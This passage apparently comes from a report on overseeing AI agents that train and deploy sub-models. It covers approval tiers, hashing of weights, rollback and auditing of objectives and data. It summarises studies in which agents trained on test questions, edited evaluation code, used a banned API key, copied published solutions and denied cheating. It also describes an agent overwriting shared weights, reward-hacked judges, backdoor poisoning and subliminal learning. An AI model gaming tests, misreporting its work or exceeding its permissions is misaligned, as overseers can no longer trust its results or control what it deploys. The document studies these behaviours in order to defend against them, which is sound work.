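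A budget is firmer, because a payment system can enforce it. FrontierML, a benchmark described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), gives an agent a computer without a graphics processor and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 for training compute and data. The stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more money. In 28% of attempts, agents added newly trained parts to existing models or trained a model from scratch. Agents with money and a free choice of method therefore often produce new weights, so whoever sets the budget is partly deciding whether a sub-model will exist.

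A spending limit would have caught the overlong training run in the last section, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the kelp repair. A small fine-tuning job can cost thirty cents, and the cost of a run has little to do with how much damage the resulting model can cause. A training budget of zero would work, but it would effectively ban training.

### Separate permissions to train and to deploy

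*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of agents that improve themselves, describes each improvement as an operation that obtains an update and then commits it. An organisation can separate these two steps by letting the agent train and save a candidate model in a closed workspace, but allowing only someone else to put it into service.

This step would have stopped the replacement in Irregular's experiment, whatever the agent's reasons and however good its kelp results were. The agent would have finished with a candidate model and a request to release it. The step also keeps most of the benefit of letting agents train models, since the agent does the slow part and a person makes one decision at the end.

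The program that serves the model needs a way to recognise approved weights. It can compute a hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and refuse to load the file unless the approver has signed the hash. The agent must not hold the signing key. The check works equally well against fine-tuning, direct edits and a merged adapter, because it tests only whether the file is the approved one. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification* recommends similar measures for an agent's own code and configuration, including write protection, integrity checks, versioning and approval of every change. Its example is an agent that rewrites its own code to switch off logging.

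A careless set-up would let an agent get round this. The coding agent in the experiment legitimately controlled the application's code. If such an agent can also read the weights, it can copy them, train the copy, start its own model server and change one line of the application to send queries there. The official model file would still have the right hash. The deployment permission therefore has to cover which model an application calls, as well as the contents of the model file.

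In the kelp case, it is fairly clear that approval to release the new weights should come from somebody responsible for every system that will load them. The person who asked for the repair was responsible for one application, but the weights would also run coding agents that other people used. That person could agree to the training but had no authority to approve the release. If nobody is responsible for all the affected systems, the organisation has to appoint someone or reduce the number of systems affected.

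An AI reviewer can help with this work, but one that runs on the shared model is a poor choice. It has the same blind spots as the agent that trained the candidate, and once the candidate is deployed, the next review will run on the altered weights.

### Review, gradual release and the way back

Before approving an update, the reviewer compares the candidate with the model it would replace. The obvious test would have been whether the candidate did better on kelp queries, and a repair that worked would have passed. The reviewer would also have had to test requests unrelated to kelp that the old model refused, to catch the lost refusal, and inspect the training data for an absorbed secret, since a tester who doesn't know the secret can hardly ask for it. A review would have stopped the harmful updates only if it covered what the model did in both of its roles.

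A gradual release sends a small share of requests to the new model while the old one handles the rest. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* requests is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose an application gets 20,000 requests a day, 5% of them go to the new model, and the fault affects one request in 10,000. The chance of the fault appearing on the first day is below 10%, and it takes 30 days to reach 95%. Somebody must also recognise the fault when it appears. In the kelp application, a gradual release would quickly expose garbled queries, but the company would learn almost nothing about a missing refusal, because people who want a column added to a table rarely make requests that a model should refuse.

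The experiment's design suggests a better way to limit the release. The agent could have trained a LoRA adapter and loaded it only for the kelp application. This would have left the shared weights unchanged, so the coding agents would have kept their refusals and their coding skill. Secrets in the training data could still have leaked through the application, so the data would still have needed checking. But the change would have affected only one translator, not everything the company runs on that model, and the person who asked for the repair may well have the authority to approve that.

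If a fault gets through anyway, the organisation needs the old weights and a quick way to switch back to them. It has to store them where the agent can't write, and a person must be able to switch back without help from any agent that runs on the new weights. Irregular's model was public, so a company using it could download it again. But a company that had fine-tuned its model could lose that work permanently if an agent overwrote the only copy.

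Some agent systems now make their updates reversible. Fan and colleagues make each update to their household agent an explicit edit that a person can read, test and undo. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that leaves the model fixed and lets an agent rewrite only the software around it. The system keeps edits inside one workspace, records each one in a versioned list, and restores individual files when an edit turns out to be ineffective. Its developers say that these measures fall short of a complete set of guardrails. One gap is that the system reverses edits for being ineffective, so it would keep an edit that improves the score but causes harm elsewhere, as the kelp update did.

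Restoring the weights also doesn't undo what the model did while it was altered. Kelp queries can change tables, and a coding agent running on the altered model may have changed code or trained further sub-models. The company has to find and check all of these changes and sub-models, which it can do only if the log records which version of the model was running at each point.

### Which sub-models need a person's approval

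Fully reviewing every sub-model would take a lot of staff time. If a company has 60 agents and each trains five small classifiers a week, approvals at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs, for runs that may each cost less than a dollar. The agents would also sit idle while they waited, and people who approve 300 similar requests a week soon stop reading them. Salesforce considers manual checks workable for one or two agents, and says that with 10 to 100 "governed autonomy becomes a must". Salesforce has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic above supports it for routine runs.

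A sensible rule would reserve human attention for the sub-models that can do the most damage. Three properties matter most. The first is reach, the number of people and systems that depend on the sub-model. The second is persistence, whether the sub-model outlasts the task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) bases its main distinction on persistence, separating changes that improve the current solution from those that persistently alter how the agent handles later tasks. The third is ability to act, what the sub-model's output can cause before a person looks at it.

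| Level | Which sub-models belong here | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Used for one task, with results that go only to the person who set it, who can check them and have the work redone | No individual approval; the agent logs the run and keeps the model |
| Standing | Kept after the task or used by other people, but its output is only information or advice | Approval in advance for a class of runs, with a named owner, an expiry date and tests before release |
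| Individual | Changes a model that other systems share, runs an agent, or triggers actions that are hard to undo | A person approves the training and, separately, the release |

A single property is enough to move a sub-model to a stricter level of approval. The support-message classifier is routine while it sorts one batch, but it needs a standing approval if the agent saves it for next month. A one-off classifier that picks which customer accounts to close needs individual approval if the closures happen automatically, even though it only outputs yes or no. The kelp update also needs individual approval, because other systems share the model. For an adapter that only the translator uses, the level would depend on whether the application runs the queries immediately or shows them to the user first.

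The table leaves out the sensitivity of the training data, which needs its own rule. People should be able to query a text-writing sub-model only if they are also allowed to read its training data. An agent with access to payroll records could then train a model on them for the payroll department, but not for the whole company.

The parent agent shouldn't decide which level applies, because choosing a lower level would let it finish its task faster. The organisation can enforce the levels through the environments where models run. A routine sub-model would run only in a workspace with no connection to live systems. When the task ended, the workspace would move the model to an archive that the agent can't load from. To use the model again, the agent would have to request a standing approval.

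Even so, the rule applies to each sub-model separately. An agent could train twenty routine classifiers in a single task, each using another's output, and the combined result would be much harder for the person who set the task to check than any one classifier. A cap on the number of sub-models per task would deal with the extreme cases, but it would also sometimes interrupt an agent that had a good reason to exceed it.

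## Checking the objective the sub-model is trained on

Whoever approves a training run also approves its objective, which is rarely defined in one place. An auditor has to check the loss or reward function, the data-labelling instructions, the validation set and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep. The parent agent may have created all of them, and any of them can differ from what the user wanted without producing an error message.

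### Where the objective can go wrong

The loss determines how much each mistake counts. In the support-message case, the usual loss gives every message equal weight. If 1% of messages report a dangerous product, a classifier that never uses that category can still be right 99% of the time. The agent can correct for this by giving each category *y* a weight $c_y$, so that training maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} c_y \log P_\Phi(y \mid x)$$

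A large weight on danger reports makes the classifier catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much a missed report harms the company, which the agent can't learn from the messages. If all the weights are equal, the auditor should ask whether anyone chose to make them equal.

A faulty reward function can do more damage, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions, with GPT-4o judging which answers were right. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers that passed contained the reference answer. The model had learned a style of formatting, with headings, bullet points and bold type, that the judge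 accepted. Testing on separate questions didn't reveal the problem, because the judging there was just as easy to fool. Every other model and mix of rewards in the same series of runs behaved normally, so a reward function that worked in one run may fail in the next.

Labelling instructions tend to fail on borderline cases. For example, "Choose the category that fits best" doesn't settle whether a refund request caused by a billing fault belongs under refunds or billing. The agent will pick one, perhaps consistently, and the classifier will learn that choice as if the company had made it. A quick check is to have two employees label fifty borderline messages using the written instructions, and see where their labels differ from the agent's.

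A validation set can reject good work, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function with a particular name, so many valid solutions failed. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. Specialists built both benchmarks, and a validation set that an agent writes in a few minutes is unlikely to be better.

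The last part of the objective is the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Lambert, in a course on training language models, notes that developers use benchmark scores to decide which checkpoint to ship. Parent agents mostly do the same and keep the checkpoint with the highest score. That can be the wrong choice if a checkpoint with slightly higher accuracy misses twice as many danger reports. Choosing the highest score also makes the reported score too high.

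### How choosing the best checkpoint inflates its score

HumanEval, the coding test in the run described earlier, has 164 problems. Suppose a model would solve 37% of all problems of this kind. Its score on any particular 164 will vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{164}} \approx 0.038$$

or about 3.8 percentage points. Now suppose the agent saves 20 checkpoints, all exactly this good. Their scores will still differ, and the agent will keep the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore seem about 7 points better than it is, at 44%. With only two checkpoints the inflation would be about 2 points, and with 100 it would be over 9.

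The errors usually aren't independent, because the checkpoints come from the same run and answer the same questions. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation in points is

$$1.87 \times 3.8 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation to about 3.5 points. If some checkpoints are better than others, part of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead is real, and the inflation is smaller still.

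The agent can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and scoring it once on another, but this makes the final score less precise. If the agent reserves half of HumanEval for the final score, the standard error rises to 5.3 points. On PostTrainBench, agents are allowed to run the actual test as often as they like, so their scores include some of this inflation even when they follow every rule. An auditor can estimate the inflation only if the agent reports every checkpoint it tried.

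### What agents did on PostTrainBench

When Rank and colleagues extended PostTrainBench to more agents, its model judge raised 23 flags against five of them for contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The agents had used four routes:

| Route | Example | What could expose it |
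|---|---|---|
| Load the test as training data | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times | A list of every dataset the agent loaded |
| Copy test questions into a script as "synthetic" examples | Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to function names but left the logic and test cases identical | A comparison with the test that ignores names |
| Write examples to fit known failures | Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training data for them | The order of the agent's actions, and a score on fresh questions |
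| Use a dataset that contains copies | Opus 4.6 loaded a public coding dataset with problems derived from HumanEval | The history of that dataset |

Several agents were easy to catch because they described what they were doing in their scripts. MiniMax wrote in a comment that its script repeated the data "to overfit to GPQA", the science test. Opus 4.6 labelled the examples in one of its scripts as exact copies of questions 69 and 70. An agent that left out such comments would be harder to catch.

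Writing training examples to fit known test failures is a grey area. The judge's instructions allow agents to view the test questions, and human engineers also study what their models get wrong. But once the agent has trained the model to fix those failures, the score no longer measures how well the model will do on new questions. The agent can avoid this problem by studying failures on a separate set of questions.

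Some of the violations may have been accidents. On Hugging Face, the function-calling test's evaluation questions are in a section named "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly took that label literally and trained three of the four base models on the questions. A hurried engineer might make the same mistake, but training on the evaluation questions makes the score worthless even when it is accidental.

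Agents broke other rules too. After its own attempts produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted a version of Qwen3-1.7B that its makers had already tuned, and admitted this in a comment in its script. A company that only needs a working model might accept this if the agent tells it, but any record that lists the model as the agent's own work would be false. In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, edited the evaluation software to raise its score.

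The API case shows how an agent can stop following a rule partway through a task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI access key for the creative writing evaluation, and a rule in the evaluation script banned any other use. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used the key to have GPT-4o mini write examples, without mentioning the ban. Rank and colleagues think the ban had dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The conference version of the paper describes the same kinds of cheating.

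### Whether more capable agents break more rules

The data from Rank and colleagues don't support a general trend of more capable agents breaking more rules. They see a correlation because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, and they suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, while the judge flagged both Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which scored only 10.3% and 9.5%.

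The raw counts are also misleading because Opus 4.6 ran every task three times and Kimi K2.5 only once. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5 cheated on four different tests in 28 runs, so its rate was also at least 14%. Kimi K2.5 used subtle methods too, though it was not the strongest agent. It read the files behind the health-advice test, worked out the test's themes and marking criteria, and wrote training data to match.

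Newer results suggest the opposite. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested leading models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models. How a developer trains its models may well affect cheating more than how capable they are.

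A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an added opening line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this line as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier post. Still, the result is a good reason to check a sub-model even if its parent agent did well in a test for cheating.

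### Test sets the agent cannot see

A hidden test set contains examples that the agent never sees and that somebody else uses to score the finished model. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built an experiment around one. They gave seven agents small prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that improved the score on a visible test but not on a hidden one. In one task, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a particular user, and the agent has to predict

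$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* holds the row's 50 features, β is the general pattern that a model should learn, and $b_e$ is an offset specific to entity *e*. The same entities appear in the training data and the visible test, so an agent can average the known values for each entity and skip most of the learning. The hidden test contains only new entities, so there are no known values to average.

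Two model judges classed 57.1% of the solutions they assessed as reward hacking. On tasks with a numerical target, the median difference between hidden and visible error was 1.005 for these solutions and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen both scores, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But a gap that large would alert an auditor who had only the two scores.

The written objective was arguably responsible for some of that 57.1%. The agents' instructions set the goal as the lowest possible error, and a sample log included the entry "try target mean by group", which is close to the shortcut. Using a customer's history is good practice if the same customers will come back, and nobody had told the agents that the hidden test would contain only new ones. However, half of the runs included an explicit warning against these shortcuts, and their rate was still 54.0%.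 Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in most of their runs that both judges flagged, sometimes treating it as a clever strategy and sometimes as a doubtful one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no contamination flags on PostTrainBench but took the shortcut in 62.2% of cases here, so having no flags under one set of rules evidently doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave under another.

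For the support-message classifier, an employee could label 300 messages and keep them off the agent's machine, so that the test doesn't repeat the agent's misreadings. The employee should report the score on these messages only once, at the end. If the agent sees the score after every attempt, it can use it to choose between versions of the classifier, which inflates the score again.

Even if the sub-model's training data contains no test questions, the base model may have seen them during its original training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found that later training can revive the dormant effects of this contamination. Testing on messages written after the base model came out avoids the problem.

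### Evaluation code and limits the agent cannot change

The agent needs to be able to run the evaluation but not alter it. The easiest arrangement is a separate service that receives a model and returns a score. That would have stopped the agent that edited the evaluation software, but an unaltered evaluator can still give a false result. In one PostTrainBench run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with the wrong chat template (the pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's). The evaluation script chose a template based on the type of model, so the agent relabelled its model as another type to get the template it wanted. It disclosed this in its final message. To prevent such relabelling, the service has to check the configuration of the model it receives.

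*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, a program that searches benchmarks for design flaws of this sort and helps patch them. Auditing a new evaluator for each small sub-model would take more time than it saves, so an organisation would do better to audit one and have all its agents use it.

Agents also mustn't be able to find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early trials in which agents could read the answer key because files from previous evaluations were still in their workspace. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had a model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The agent found the published solution on the web and copied it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and found the solution in the project's version history in 9%. A company's own task seldom has a published solution, so the bigger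 risk there is the agent's access to the validation labels.

A written rule helps, but much less reliably than a technical barrier. The warning in Prasad and colleagues' experiment lowered the cheating rate by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. They also reran PostTrainBench on HumanEval without its four rules against specific cheats, and the agent cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the full rules. One of the cheating runs took a small Qwen model to 99.4% in two hours, whereas ten hours under the full rules had produced 53.0%. The samples are tiny, but they are a reason to keep the rules in the prompt. An auditor should also be suspicious of a score as high as 99.4% from a model that small.

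Asking agents to keep better records had mixed results. Explicit cheating occurred in two of three PostTrainBench runs, but in none of three further runs where one added line told the agent to log its experiments. Prasad and colleagues then tried a stronger instruction in their main experiment, requiring agents to judge whether each attempt was valid as they logged it. The rate was 56.3% with this instruction and 55.6% without it.

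A technical barrier would have prevented the API violation. If the evaluation service holds the key and the agent never does, the agent can't misuse it in the seventh hour, whatever has dropped out of its context. Some rules are harder to enforce this way. For example, a network filter can block the page where a test is published, but it can't block every dataset that contains a copy.

### Comparing the reward with the request

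Before training starts, someone other than the agent can check whether the reward code measures each requirement in the user's request. For the support messages, no part of the code would measure "reaches a team that can help", because the reward measures only agreement with the agent's labels.

The reviewer can then try to earn a high reward without doing the work, by submitting a blank answer, the same answer to every question, or an answer made up only of headings. This takes minutes because it needs no training. It won't find every flaw in the reward, since a training run makes thousands of attempts and the reviewer makes ten.

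*Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes a test that catches a common shortcut. A model sees some labelled plants and has to write a rule such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". It can instead list each plant's label, as in "plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe", and a naive checker will accept the list. If the tester renames the plants and checks again, a real rule still works but the list fails. An auditor could test the message classifier in the same way by changing customers' names and order numbers, which shouldn't affect the category.

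Rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies, need two different checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish exploiting the judge, where the model gets credit for criteria it hasn't met, from exploiting an incomplete rubric, where it meets every criterion but the list leaves out something that matters. They evaluate the trained model with three judges from different model families, so that fooling one isn't enough. Judges using the same incomplete rubric would presumably all miss the omission, and only a comparison with the original request would reveal it.

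*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser, a program that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score, that exploited the judge. The optimiser detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and added an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The boilerplate broke no rule, and the score rose even though it added nothing of substance.

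### Judges that read the code and data

PostTrainBench's original judge was a GPT-5.1 Codex agent that read the code from each run. It gave separate verdicts on whether the training data included test material and whether the agent under review had used a forbidden model. The judge's instructions could lead to inconsistent verdicts, because they list unclear overlap as a violation but also require it to report no contamination if the arguments against contamination are stronger.

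Neither verdict covered the banned use of an API, because it involved neither test questions nor fine-tuning a forbidden model. Version 1.2 filled this gap with rules on outside model services, after a general tightening in version 1.1.

Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss violations or flag honest runs, but they give no error rate. There is more evidence about other judges. Prasad and colleagues' two judges agreed on 93.6% of verdicts, and a third, from a different model family than any of the tested agents, gave a similar overall rate. Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that judges favoured agents from their own family. The two judges agreed much less on a task with random labels, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tests for agents that repair computer systems, the judges agreed more about which runs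 were relatively suspicious than about how to categorise them. Their scores may therefore be most useful for deciding which runs a person should read first.

Tuning a judge on a few examples can make it look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its answers on those 15 stayed the same, it matched the human label on 16 of the other 39. The cause is much the same as with checkpoints, since the tuning kept whichever wording did best on the 15 cases.

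False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has judges score each answer from 0 to 10, and sets the threshold separately for each judge and task so that 5% of honest answers get flagged. If a judge with that false-alarm rate checked 1,000 training runs and caught 16 of the 20 that involved cheating, it would also flag 49 honest runs, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not an automatic penalty. At the same 5% rate, 84 honest PostTrainBench runs would produce about four flags, so false alarms probably wouldn't explain all 12 of Opus 4.6's flags.

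People can also wrongly dismiss a correct flag. peralice at first thought the graders had flagged Fable 5.2 by mistake, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it said it had used. Asking the agent directly may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. A reviewer following up a flag should start with the training script and the data files, and read the agent's own explanation last.

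## Tracing the training data

The training script and data files show a reviewer which examples a sub-model learned from. They rarely show where each example came from, who had agreed to its use, or what the agent changed before training. Reviewers need this history, called the data's *provenance*, because some of the worst faults in training data aren't visible in the examples themselves.

### Where the examples come from

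*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that draws on most of the available sources of training data. Given a task description, it searches the web for suitable datasets and downloads them. If it finds none, it has a larger model write the examples. To repair a model already in service, it takes examples from the log of users' requests and corrects the wrong answers. It typically trains a classifier on only 100 to 200 examples, so a handful of bad ones can matter.

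| Source | What an auditor needs to know | What usually goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user's files and logs | Which file and version, whom the records describe, what those people agreed to, which fields the agent removed | The purpose for which the company first collected the records |
| Public datasets | Exact version, licence, and the older datasets inside it | The version, and the licences of those older datasets |
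| Scraped web pages | Address, time of download, the site's terms, a hash of the page | The page itself, which may change or vanish |
| The agent's own labels | The agent's model version, its labelling instructions, any labels it later changed | The instructions, which may exist only in the agent's context |
| Text written by a model | Exact model, any adapter, the full system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each request), the filtering rules | The system prompt and the text that the filter rejected |

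Much of this is lost by default. A script that downloads a dataset by name gets whatever version is current that day. A hash can confirm that a saved copy matches the original, but the data can't be recovered from the hash. The agent should therefore save both. Text takes up little space, and 20,000 messages of a thousand characters each come to about 20 megabytes.

Agents choose data sources mainly by their effect on the trained model's score, which is the same whether or not anyone had permission to use the data. In *DataMaster*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the open web for training data, tries out what it finds, and keeps whatever improves the trained model. It raised a small Qwen model's average on the PostTrainBench tests from 8.5% to 31.2%. The system records the address, the time and a hash for every external data point, which is a better record than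 most systems keep. Du and colleagues name unclear licensing as one of the difficulties of searching the web, but the fields they list for each dataset cover its format, size and relevance, not its licence.

Agents often give weak reasons for the data they choose. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 665,000 examples of images with text and asked them to pick 10,000 for training a fixed model. Claude Code's selections achieved 59% of the improvement that the full set gives, using 1.5% of the data. But it based its choices on concrete evidence, such as the previous model's errors, in only 57% of rounds. Its notes tended to give aims like "increase diversity" that would fit almost any change. Claude Opus 4.7 both powered this agent and graded the rounds, so the 57% may be too high.

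In one of these runs, the agent left all the text-only examples out of its first round. Two rounds later it added 500 of them back, but the score fell, so it dropped them permanently. That may have been the right choice for a test about images. In the support-message case, an agent could drop every message in Spanish for the same reason, and the remaining data would look normal. An auditor would notice only if the agent had recorded how many examples of each kind it rejected.

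Kang and colleagues then required the agent to cite specific evidence before each change. The share of grounded rounds rose to 91%, but the average score fell from 33.7 to 32.9. When they instead required the agent to adapt a published method, the share reached 100% and the average score rose to 34.0. So requiring better reasons doesn't have to lower performance, though the effect depends on the kind of reason required.

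### Poisoned examples

*Data poisoning* means adding examples to a training set to make the model misbehave. The planted behaviour is often a *backdoor*, which stays inactive until a particular trigger phrase appears in the model's input. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully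 poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

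Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a parent agent does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

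Gibberish is a mild form of harm, chosen because it is easy to measure, and more elaborate behaviours may need more examples. Further training on clean data also weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, but only slowly and by amounts that varied with how the poison was inserted. An agent that fine-tunes a poisoned base model can't rely on its own clean data to remove the backdoor.

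The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant whatever the size of the training set, so they are easier to find by inspection in a small set. If 250 of 20,000 examples are poisoned (1.25%), a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If 50 are enough for the attack, the chance falls to 53%. The reviewer also has to recognise that the example is poisoned. Random tokens stand out, but a billing complaint labelled "general feedback" looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

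Provenance lets the reviewer group the mistakes by source. Forty mislabelled complaints scattered over two years are probably accidents, but forty that share a phrase and arrived in one week from three new accounts need an explanation. An agent that learns from its logs is especially vulnerable to planted examples, because anyone who can send the company a message can write a training example. Even without an attacker, logs are poor training data. In tests by Atreja and colleagues on increasingly noisy logs, retraining on everything lowered scores by up to 43 points, while their agent, which filtered the logs first, maintained or improved performance each time.

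### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their main experiment, which works like this:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
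2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. It never sees the system prompt.
5. The experimenters ask the student 50 questions along the lines of "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

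A student model trained on the output of a teacher that loves cats often mentions cats itself. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues got much larger effects from the Qwen model by varying the conditions. In their most extreme case, the student of a teacher that loved wolves mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. It did so only when it was tested with the same system prompt it had been trained with, and the rate fell to 0.9% under a different one.

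*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to pick the same numbers learns the same shift, and so becomes fond of cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's internal activity as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

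Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out in simplified form. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher then acquires a trait, which moves its weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

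$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step goes partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the training data are about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the guarantee no longer applies.

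The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with small networks, students learned more as the teacher moved further from their shared starting point, but less once it had moved very far. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) points out that the theorem also doesn't show how strongly a trait will pass from teacher to student.

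Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA. It was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It still matters here because parent agents often use LoRA.

Most of the evidence suggests that a teacher's traits transfer to a student only when both have the same base model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one. Madl found an exception in experiments where a student learned to match a teacher's outputs while the training ignored one brand-like name completely. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to an average of 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because the teacher's preference also affected related words. Different language models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways, so this kind of transfer doesn't depend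 on a shared base model, and using a different one lowers the risk without removing it.

### Why a content filter misses this and a record of authorship does not

A content filter looks for words or topics, so it finds nothing to remove in a list of numbers. Filtering may also help transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the filter removed 39% to 84% of what three biased teachers wrote, but at most 3 of 400 answers from unbiased ones. The remaining data covered only 22 to 52 of the original 60 prompts, and which examples remained may itself have carried information about the trait. That can't be the full explanation, since traits also passed between larger models whose data the filter left mostly intact. But an auditor who read only the remaining examples would find each one clean and miss the obvious warning in the number rejected.

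Results on rewriting the data are mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, while Madl cites others in which paraphrasing was not a reliable defence. Testing for the teacher's trait can also fail, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

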